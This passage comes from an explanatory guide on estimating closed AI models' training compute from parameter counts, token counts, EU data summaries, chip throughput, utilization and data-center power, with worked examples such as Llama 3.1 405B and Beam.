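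*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) aims for a lower bound instead. Nikolić gave models short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and measured how often they predicted the next word. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, so differences in accuracy should mostly reflect size. For 19 dense open models, the predicted sizes were all within a factor of two of the true sizes. For each mixture-of-experts model, Nikolić used the larger of half the predicted size and the size of the largest dense model it clearly outperformed. On 16 open models, this bound never exceeded the true total, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of it, so no standard multiplier can turn the bound into an estimate.

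Nikolić's bounds for closed models include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The GPT-4o bound is reasonably compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion and with the roughly 390 billion that GPT-4o's score corresponds to on Li's current line. For GPT-4.1, Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion, while Nikolić's prediction before he halved it was 122 billion. Nikolić's bound is safer to rely on than Li's estimate, but it leaves the model's actual size almost entirely uncertain.

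### Leaks and released weights

The most useful leak so far concerns GPT-4. According to unofficial reports, it had 280 billion active parameters and OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, put these figures into the 6ND rule:

6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Other reported details give a second estimate of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on 25,000 A100s running for 90 days at 33% utilization. The agreement is reassuring, but the source of each number matters. If one person leaked all of them, the match shows only that the leak is consistent, since someone who invented or guessed the figures could have made them fit.

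It also matters whether a leaked parameter count is the total or only the parameters active for each token. The usual figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion, is the total, and using it as N would overstate compute by a factor of six.

Sometimes a developer later releases a model's weights, which are its parameter values. The accompanying files list the layers, widths and experts, so anyone can count the active and total parameters exactly. However, the released version may differ from the one the company sold earlier under the same name.

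### From parameters to compute

| Evidence | Parameters it reflects |
|---|---|
| Speed with one request at a time | Active |
| Speed with large batches | Total, plus the key-value cache |
| Price of input tokens | Active |
| Price of output tokens | A mixture of both, plus the cache |
| Recall of facts or famous texts | Total |
| Leaks | Whichever the source reports |
| Released weights | Both |

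Li found that total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did. Sturgeon and Chan agree, but they think the narrow range of active parameter counts among the open models exaggerates the gap.

A total parameter count has to be converted to active parameters before it goes into the 6ND rule, and the ratio between the two is usually another guess. Kimi K2 has 32 times as many total parameters as active ones, while Nesov assumed a ratio of about 8 for a large closed model. A model with 1.5 trillion total parameters would have 47 billion active ones at the first ratio and 190 billion at the second. Erdil's figure for GPT-4o also has to be converted, because he derived it by scaling down GPT-4. If GPT-4o had the same ratio as GPT-4, only about 35 billion of its 200 billion parameters would be active.

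Errors in N grow when the token count is unknown too. A common shortcut is to assume that the developer used a fixed number of tokens per parameter, k. Then D = k × N, and the 6ND rule becomes:

Training compute = 6 × N × (k × N) = 6k × N²

When the number of training tokens is estimated from the parameter count N, an error in N enters the compute estimate twice. At 60 tokens per parameter, a model with 150 billion active parameters would take 9 trillion tokens and 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the true count is 300 billion, the same assumption gives 18 trillion tokens and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling N quadruples the compute estimate, which in this case moves the model from below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP to well above it.

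Larger errors are squared too. If N is known within a factor of 3.2, compute is known only within a factor of about 10, even if k is exactly right. For Kimi K2, the 32-fold error from using total parameters would grow to about 1,000-fold if the token count were estimated from the same wrong N. With separate evidence about the number of tokens, the error is not squared, so a twofold error in N causes only a twofold error in compute.

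## Estimating how many tokens a model was trained on

The other input to the 6ND rule is D, the number of training tokens. Outsiders can estimate it from the model's size, from the figures other developers publish, from leaks, and from the data summaries that EU law requires. For a closed model, the high estimate is usually about ten times the low one.

### Compute-optimal ratios

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller one on many. In 2022 DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* put it at about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, from 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters to 21 trillion for one with a trillion. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier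 DeepMind model four times as large that took the same compute.

One of the paper's three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, or 60 tokens per parameter, instead of 67 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, refitted that method and got results in line with the other two. It also cites later research in which better data lowered the best ratio.

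Meta ran similar experiments on its own data for Llama 3. From the results, it estimated that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. In Meta's fit, the best ratio rises by roughly 15–20% for each tenfold increase in compute. Scaling from these figures to another budget is more reliable than using the rounded coefficients in Meta's paper, which give only 10.5 trillion tokens for 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

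Both ratios are for dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the inactive parameters let the model store more without adding compute per token. For a given compute budget, it is therefore better to make the active part smaller and train on more tokens. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found this pattern at every compute budget it tested, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also found it at five budgets.

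Nesov turned the pattern into a rule of thumb. He starts from Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter and multiplies by three if one parameter in eight is active, giving 120, or by six if one in 32 is active, giving 240. Adjusting the ratio upward for sparser models is well supported, but the multipliers are much less certain. *Parameters vs FLOPs* used models far smaller than commercial ones and ignored memory and communication overhead, which may grow as models become sparser.

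### Why developers overtrain

The compute-optimal ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but developers also pay to run their models. Running a model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it did in training, running it has taken as much compute as training it. A smaller model trained on more tokens can match a larger one and costs less to run. Training past the compute-optimal ratio for this reason is called overtraining.

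*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes an example with modest use, in which a model processes 200 billion tokens for users. A model with 7 billion parameters and 276 billion training tokens takes 1.44 × 10^22 FLOP for training and use combined. A model with 5.4 billion parameters and 367 billion training tokens reaches the same quality with 1.40 × 10^22 FLOP. Counting use therefore raises the best ratio of training tokens to parameters from 39 to 68, although the saving in compute is under 3%. Heavier use raises the ratio further.

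Some developers also have a model answer each question many times and then select from or combine the answers. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that a developer who plans to do this should overtrain substantially, whatever the training budget.

Developers can train models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 and 210 tokens per parameter. Both were still improving at that point, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models, which anyone can download, had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had about 400 tokens per active parameter, or about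 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### A worked example

Suppose a closed model has 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3.

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40 | Llama 3 | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 120 | Nesov, one parameter in eight active | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
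| 300 | Moderate overtraining | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 400 | Open-weight models in 2025 | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

For a model with 100 billion parameters, ratios of 20 to 300 tokens per parameter give 2 to 30 trillion training tokens and 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The highest estimate is 15 times the lowest, and the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between them.

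The low end of the range is less likely than the high end. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was a good guess for a dense model in 2022, but would be a strange choice for a sparse model that millions of people will use in 2026. A ratio of 120 to 1,000 is more realistic for a recent mixture-of-experts model of this size. That gives 12 to 100 trillion tokens and 7.2 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Comparable models and earlier disclosures

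Developers of open-weight models often publish their token counts. The count here for Llama 4 Scout is Epoch AI's compute figure of 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP divided by six times the number of active parameters.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 37 billion | about 15 trillion | 400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 2,400 |
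| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 475 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 32 billion | about 30 trillion, including Kimi K2's | 950 |

The ratios differ by a factor of six, but the token counts differ by less than a factor of three. Taking D directly from comparable models is therefore often better than multiplying an uncertain ratio by an uncertain N, which also squares the error in N in the compute estimate. A reasonable starting point for a large model from 2025 or 2026 is 25 trillion tokens, within a factor of three. Some models may fall outside this range. Nesov inferred that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with only 5.1 billion active parameters, needed 100 to 200 trillion tokens.

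The developer's own earlier models are a weaker guide because datasets have grown quickly. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first LLaMA in early 2023, about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024 and about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. An older model's token count is therefore best treated as a likely minimum for a newer one. OpenAI's last published count, 300 billion tokens for GPT-3, is too old to help with any current model.

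### Leaks

The best-documented leak of a token count concerns PaLM 2, a language model that Google announced in May 2023 without giving its size. CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) drew on internal documents to report 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.4 × 10^11) × (3.6 × 10^12) = 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Google declined to comment, but the leak is consistent with its earlier public statement that PaLM 2 is smaller than the original PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

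PaLM 2 is also a useful test of the ratio method. Google said it used "compute-optimal scaling", so an outsider who knew only the parameter count would probably have assumed 20 tokens per parameter. That gives 6.8 trillion tokens, almost twice the leaked figure, which works out at 11 per parameter. The original PaLM's ratio would have given a less accurate estimate. Google trained that model on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter, which would imply only about 490 billion for PaLM 2.

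Leaked documents can still mislead. PaLM 2 came in four sizes, and CNBC did not specify which one the figures described. The article also gives 1.5 trillion tokens for LaMDA, an older Google model. That is suspiciously close to the 1.56 trillion *words* Google had reported for LaMDA's data, and a text normally has more tokens than words.

### The supply of text

The amount of usable text sets a rough upper limit on D. Epoch AI estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

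A ceiling of 300 trillion tokens would allow 3,000 tokens per parameter for the model with 100 billion active parameters, so it rules out very little. It matters more for larger models. Nesov considered whether OpenAI could have overtrained a model with about 260 billion active parameters to ten times his ratio of 120 tokens per parameter. That would take about 310 trillion tokens, which he thought unlikely. But he argued that a developer can repeat text about five times without losing much, in which case 60 trillion tokens of good text would be enough.

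Adding up the sizes of the datasets a developer could have used gives another rough estimate. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5* lists more than 27 datasets with about 500 trillion tokens in total, and estimates that more than 70 trillion would remain after cleaning. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI may not have trained on all the data it could access, and the result depends heavily on how much text the cleaning removes.

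### The EU's size bands

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model. Developers have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

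The bands are too broad to separate one large model from another. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model in the top band, where OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compares summaries for 11 models and finds six in the top band and five in the middle one. The six include Grok 4.5, a flagship model from xAI, and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Only Bria gave a more precise figure, of up to 19.2 billion tokens.

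The top band still gives a rough minimum. In the worked example, it would raise the lower end of the first range from 2 to 10 trillion tokens, and the compute from 1.2 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The minimum isn't strict, because the Commission measures the data after filtering but before training, so a developer might prepare 12 trillion tokens and sample only 9 trillion of them. The middle band isn't a strict maximum either, because D also counts repeated passes. Developers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which keep changing.

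Some models have no summary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries, and 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. It can also be unclear which models a summary covers. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Google for publishing one document for a family of models despite significant differences in how it trained them.

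### What blurs the number

It isn't always clear whether a published token count includes repeated passes over the same data. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the last trillion was new data or a partial second pass. This doesn't affect the compute estimate, because the total is 9 trillion tokens either way. But if a developer gives only the size of its dataset, the model could have been trained on several times that many tokens.

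Synthetic text counts towards D like any other text, but it makes estimates based on the supply of human writing less reliable. OpenAI confirms in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but doesn't give an amount. Developers of open-weight models often withhold the amount too, and the synthetic share is missing for several models in a tracker by Tramel.

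**Images, audio and video.** The number of tokens depends on how the developer converts the material. A billion images at 1,024 tokens each come to about a trillion tokens. A million hours of video, at one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, come to 0.9 trillion. Transcripts alone of the same video would come to about 12 billion tokens, assuming 150 spoken words a minute. OpenAI says it represented GPT-6 Astra's audio and video partly through transcripts, so the hours in its summary don't give a reliable token count.

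A developer can continue pretraining an older model instead of starting again, and then announce only the new tokens. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Counting only the new tokens would give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting all 30.5 trillion gives about 6.0 × 10^24. The error can be much larger when the added training is short. If a company trains another developer's model on 1 trillion more tokens after an original 15 trillion, its EU summary needs to cover only the added trillion. An estimate based on that summary would be one-sixteenth of the true total. The summary should name the original model, so that field is worth checking first. In that field, OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of a prior model.

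Developers use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Meta's tokenizer for Llama 3 fits an average of 3.94 characters of English into a token, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same text becomes about 20% fewer tokens. An estimate that starts from a quantity of text or from another developer's dataset needs to account for this difference, unless the count is already in the model's own tokens.

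Tokens that a model generates during reinforcement learning need a separate estimate and should not be added to the pretraining total.

### How wide the interval should be

Epoch AI uses the same three confidence classes for dataset size as for compute, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The finer distinctions below are judgements based on the spread of the cases above, not measured error rates.

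| Evidence | Reasonable 90% interval for D |
|---|---|
| Developer's own count, covering every stage of pretraining | Within about 10% |
| Developer's dataset size, number of passes unknown | From the stated size to about five times as much |
| Press report based on internal documents | Within a factor of 2 |
| Open-weight models of similar date and size | Within a factor of 3 |
| Tokens-per-parameter ratio, with N, sparsity and release date known | Within a factor of 3 |
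| Tokens-per-parameter ratio, with only N known | Within a factor of 4 or more |
| Developer's previous model, one or two years older | From the same number to ten times as many |
| List of datasets the developer could have used | Within a factor of 10 |
| Top EU band for text | At least about 10 trillion, with no upper limit |
| Supply of text | Up to about 300 trillion, or more with repeated or synthetic data |

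## Calculating compute from chips, training time and utilization

An outsider who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can estimate training compute without knowing N or D:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilization

Utilization here means the share of peak throughput that goes into necessary model computation.

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI gave only the chip type and the chip time, roughly 2,500 V100-days for one version of the model. The V100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the A100, and its listed speed with 16-bit numbers is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

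2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI had to assume the precision and the utilization. It assumed 16-bit numbers because a large company has good reason to avoid the slower 32-bit ones. It would normally have assumed 30 to 40% utilization, and chose 30% because the V100's fastest circuits reach full speed only with certain layer sizes. At 40%, the result would be 1.1 × 10^22.

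### Peak throughput

A chip's peak speed depends on the numerical precision used. For the H100, Nvidia gives 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers (BF16) and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers (FP8). An 8-bit number takes half as much space as a 16-bit one, so the chip can feed twice as many numbers into its arithmetic circuits at once. But training in FP8 is usually less than twice as fast, because developers keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

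The utilization reported for an FP8 run may be a percentage of either the FP8 peak or the BF16 peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides by the peak for the precision in use, while *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. If each H100 performs 600 trillion useful FLOP/s in FP8, its utilization is 30% by the first convention and 61% by the second. Either percentage gives the correct compute when multiplied by its own peak, but multiplying the 61% by the FP8 peak would double the estimate, and multiplying the 30% by the BF16 peak would halve it.

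When a developer doesn't disclose the numerical precision used in training, the project's date and size can help to infer it. Epoch AI assumes 32-bit numbers for most models from before 2019 and 16-bit numbers for large corporate models after that. For a large model from 2025 or 2026, the choice is usually between BF16 and FP8. The precision of small academic projects can be harder to judge. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits, so the possible compute estimates differ by up to a factor of four.

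A more common mistake is to use a datasheet speed that assumes sparsity, meaning that half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Nvidia often advertises this speed, which Epoch AI points out is relevant only to running a finished model. It is twice the speed that applies to training, and sometimes only an asterisk marks the difference. The H100 is especially confusing because its 16-bit speed with sparsity and its 8-bit speed without it are both 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Using that number for a BF16 run doubles the compute estimate.

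Some listed speeds are also for a board with several chips. Epoch AI's older guide has a table of average speeds for papers that don't name their hardware, and it gives 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit training in 2019. That is faster than an A100, which came out a year later. The number matches Google's specification for a board of four TPU v3 chips, so the table probably mixes boards with single chips.

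Chips don't always run at the speeds listed on their datasheets. *LLMQ* (2025), a study of training on cheaper chips, measured an Nvidia L40S at 270 trillion FLOP/s in a large matrix multiplication, three quarters of its advertised 362 trillion. A 5060 Ti, a consumer graphics chip, reached 108% of its listed speed. These differences don't affect a compute estimate as long as it uses the same listed peak that was used to calculate the utilization figure.

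### Chips and time

The chip count in the formula is the number of chips used for the run, which is often smaller than the number in the cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in a cluster of 24,000 H100s but used at most 16,384 of them. The AI company Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model from 2026, on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares or for less urgent work, so the racks held 6,912 chips.

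Calendar time also overstates the useful work. When one chip fails, the whole job may have to stop, restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the steps since then. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of these losses. Pretraining lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Other uses of the cluster took 1.7 days, and the job restarted 103 times. Training typically resumed after about 10 minutes but took another 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal speed.

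Reflection introduced fixes that raised the productive share to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps. Meta reports more than 90% for Llama 3.1 405B, even though training stopped 466 times in 54 days.

An estimate based on a training run's start and end dates should either multiply by the productive share of that time or use a utilization figure averaged over all hours, including unproductive ones. Developers usually publish the higher utilization figure for normal running, so multiplying it by calendar time alone overestimates compute.

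### Two definitions of utilization

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass require:

MFU = tokens per second × necessary FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

When Meta trained the first LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter version, each A100 processed about 380 tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 3.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is 1.48 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, or 47.5% of the A100's peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.5%, mainly because it also counts the FLOP used for attention.

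Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including recomputation done to save memory. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) adapted the definitions of HFU and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from Google's paper on PaLM. It reports that a model with 530 billion parameters, trained on 2,240 A100s, reached an MFU of 42.1% with full recomputation and 54.2% with a method that avoids most recomputation.

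Calculating training compute from chips and training time requires model FLOP utilization (MFU), not hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which also counts recomputed activations. Full recomputation takes 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, so an MFU of 42.1% corresponds to an HFU of about 56%. Using the HFU here would overestimate compute by a third. With little recomputation, using HFU instead makes little difference. In one study, a model with a trillion parameters had an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%.

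Published utilization figures are sometimes mislabeled. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run whose software reported an MFU of 26%, while counters on the chips showed 34%. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33%. The paper calls this figure MFU too, but by the usual definition it is HFU. An outsider estimating the run's compute should use 26%.

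Monitoring software often displays a "GPU utilization" figure, which is useless for estimating compute because it can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory. In December 2026, Nvidia (2026) introduced another measure, Tensor Flop Utilization.

Developers who report MFU differ slightly in how they count the necessary operations. Reflection uses 6N and leaves out attention, which would have added about 2% in Beam's pretraining. Nvidia's benchmark instructions for Llama 3.1 405B use 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than 6N gives, so the same run would have a 9% higher MFU by Nvidia's count.

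### Typical values

The usual utilization range of 30 to 50% comes mostly from dense models. Epoch AI's older guide cites 25% for GPT-3, 43 to 52% for a project by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximise utilization, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Some of these figures may include recomputation. In a later analysis, Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 models. Utilization rose by about 10% a year across them, with a 90% interval from no growth to 20%.

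Newer models can fall well below the range. Beam's MFU was 21% in normal running and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. In such models, each expert receives only some of the tokens, so the matrix multiplications are smaller and use the chips less efficiently. Faster chips make this worse because memory speeds have grown more slowly than arithmetic speeds.

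Utilization fell further when Reflection trained Beam on longer sequences, to 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. Part of this drop is probably because Reflection's count of computation leaves out attention, which takes more computation in long sequences.

Engineering choices that outsiders can't see also affect utilization. Reflection found that one small routine was taking up so much of each chip that it delayed communication with other chips. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%.

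### Testing the method on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published both the chip time and the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so the method can be tested on it. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours. At peak speed, that would be:

(3.084 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 35% of the 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP that the chips could theoretically have performed in the training time. An outsider who assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16% too high. Assuming 30 to 50% gives a range of 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the reported figure.

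The 35% is lower than the 38 to 43% that Meta reports for normal running. Two causes probably explain most of the difference.

- **Lost time.** The chip-hours appear to include interruptions. If 90% of the time was productive, a utilization of 35% over all hours means about 38% while the model was training.
- **Attention.** The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is the result of the 6ND rule, which leaves attention out. Meta's utilization figures almost certainly include it. At 131,072 tokens, attention adds about 67% to the computation, so leaving it out of the reported 38% would mean that the chips had really run at 64% of their peak, which is implausibly fast. Across the whole run, attention probably added about 5%, because only 800 billion tokens came in the stage with longer sequences.

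Together, the two corrections raise the 35% to about 40%, in the middle of Meta's range. Two smaller factors may also have lowered the 35% figure. Meta's figures are for batches of 16 million tokens, but the run started with 4 million and reached 16 million only after 2.87 trillion tokens. Smaller batches give each chip less work between exchanges of data, which tends to lower utilization. The chip-hours may also include post-training, while the compute figure covers only pretraining.

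Two of Meta's published figures are easy to mistake for this model's training time. The model card's total of 39.3 million H100-hours covers all three sizes of Llama 3.1, so using it for the 405B model alone would make utilization look like 27%. The 54 days in Meta's paper cover only the period for which Meta counted interruptions. On 16,384 chips, the 405B model's 30.84 million H100-hours take 78 days, so using 54 days would leave out almost a third of the chip time.

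### A harder case

Reflection has also published enough to test the method on Beam, which it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives:

6 × (2.34 × 10^10) × (2.38 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The chip version Reflection used has a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in BF16. Running 6,144 of them at that speed for 21.9 days would give 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilization over all hours was 13%. This is close to the 14% given by multiplying Reflection's average MFU of 18% by its productive share of 77%.

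An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but assumed 40% utilization would have estimated 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP for Beam's pretraining. That is just over three times the true figure, and it would wrongly put the pretraining above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives its best confidence class, within a factor of three, to estimates in which utilization is the only assumption, but this estimate would have fallen outside that range.

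One model isn't enough to establish a new typical value, but 40% utilization is a risky assumption for a recent mixture-of-experts model. A more cautious starting point is 25% over all hours, with an uncertainty of a factor of two either way, which covers everything from Beam's 13% to the top of the usual range. For a large dense model, 35% over all hours is a better assumption, and the error is likely to be under a third.

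### How much each factor matters

The formula multiplies its factors, so an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. For example, a chip count 20% too high makes the estimate 20% too high. The figures below are judgements based on the cases above.

| Factor | With good information | With poor information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Within a few percent, from the developer's count for the run | 10–50% too high, if the count covers the whole cluster |
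| Time | Within about 10%, from chip-hours for that model alone | 10–30% too high, if all calendar time counts as productive |
| Peak throughput | Almost exact, if the chip version and precision are known | Wrong by up to a factor of two, if the precision is unknown or the figure assumes sparsity; up to four for some older models |
| Utilization, dense model | Within about 10%, from a reported MFU | Within about a third, from the usual range; a third too high if HFU replaces MFU |
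| Utilization, mixture-of-experts model | Within about 10%, from a reported MFU | Within a factor of two, starting from 25% |

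## Finding the cluster and the length of a training run

Developers of closed models rarely say how many chips a training run used, or when it started and ended. Outsiders can often work out what hardware a company had at the time. It is harder to find out how much of that hardware trained a particular model, and assuming all of it did can make an estimate several times too high.

### Evidence about clusters

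The strongest evidence is a statement by the developer, though it may be incomplete. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, says Google trained the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, on TPUv4s, chips of its own design. Google installs these chips in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods, and it combined SuperPods in several data centers for the run. The report doesn't give the number of SuperPods or the length of the run.

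Some companies disclose the size of their whole fleet instead. OpenAI put its total power capacity at 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 0.6 GW into about 384,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. That is an upper limit on the hardware OpenAI could have used for any run in 2024.

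OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so the next sources to check are announcements by the companies that own or build the data centers. Crusoe, a developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, disclosed the site's power capacity and chip count in a 2024 report, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of data centers. Chip counts in such announcements are easy to misread. For example, Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s, not 100,000.

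Permits and power contracts are the next source of evidence. Data centers in the United States normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists how many there are and how much power each supplies. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, but some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup than that. Grid operators also announce large new customers. These documents describe plans, which can change, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

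Satellite images show what a company has built, and when. They also show cooling equipment, which indicates how much power the site can use because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity.

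Most estimates from images are less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. That may be optimistic, because it adjusted its cooling model using the same sites it checks the model against. Misidentifying the type of cooling can also cause a large error. When the group mistook air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

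Estimates of chip shipments help identify which chips are in a building. Epoch AI assumes that chips begin operating about three months after they are sold, so a Microsoft building that opened in spring 2025 probably contains B200s. Shipments show roughly what chips a company owns, but not which site received them.

Press leaks are the least reliable source because outsiders usually can't check them, but a leak may be the only evidence about a particular run. A permit can show that a site has power for 100,000 chips, but not how many of them trained a given model.

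Comparing several kinds of evidence helps. Epoch AI, for example, had six estimates of the power capacity of each Abilene building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

### From megawatts to chips

Power figures may refer to the whole facility or only to its computing equipment, known as IT power. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which accounts mainly for cooling. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Some of the IT power goes to equipment outside the AI servers, which adds another 14%. The number of chips is then:

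chips = facility power ÷ (peak PUE × 1.14 × server power per chip)

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, but its server also contains processors, memory, networking and fans, which bring the total to 1,275 watts per chip. For a 150 MW facility with a peak PUE of 1.2, the calculation is:

1. 150 MW ÷ 1.2 = 125 MW of IT power
2. 125 MW ÷ 1.14 = 110 MW for AI servers
3. 110 MW ÷ 1,275 W = about 86,000 H100s

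With a peak PUE of 1.4, the same facility could run about 74,000 chips. Dividing 150 MW by the chip's own 700 watts would give 214,000, more than twice as many as the facility could run.

For 100,000 H100s, the formula gives 145 MW of IT power and 174 MW for the facility. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, estimates that a cluster of this size needs more than 150 MW of capacity and uses 1.59 terawatt-hours a year. That is an average of 182 MW, within 5% of the formula's figure for the facility.

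The type of chip makes a larger difference. If the 125 MW of IT power supplied GB200 servers, which use 1,833 watts per chip, the site would hold about 60,000 chips. Each has 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 151,000 H100s.

A figure for average power consumption needs converting to capacity. Epoch AI puts average use at 60–80% of capacity, while SemiAnalysis puts it above 80% for AI training. At 80%, a site that uses 100 MW on average has a capacity of 125 MW.

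### GPT-4.5

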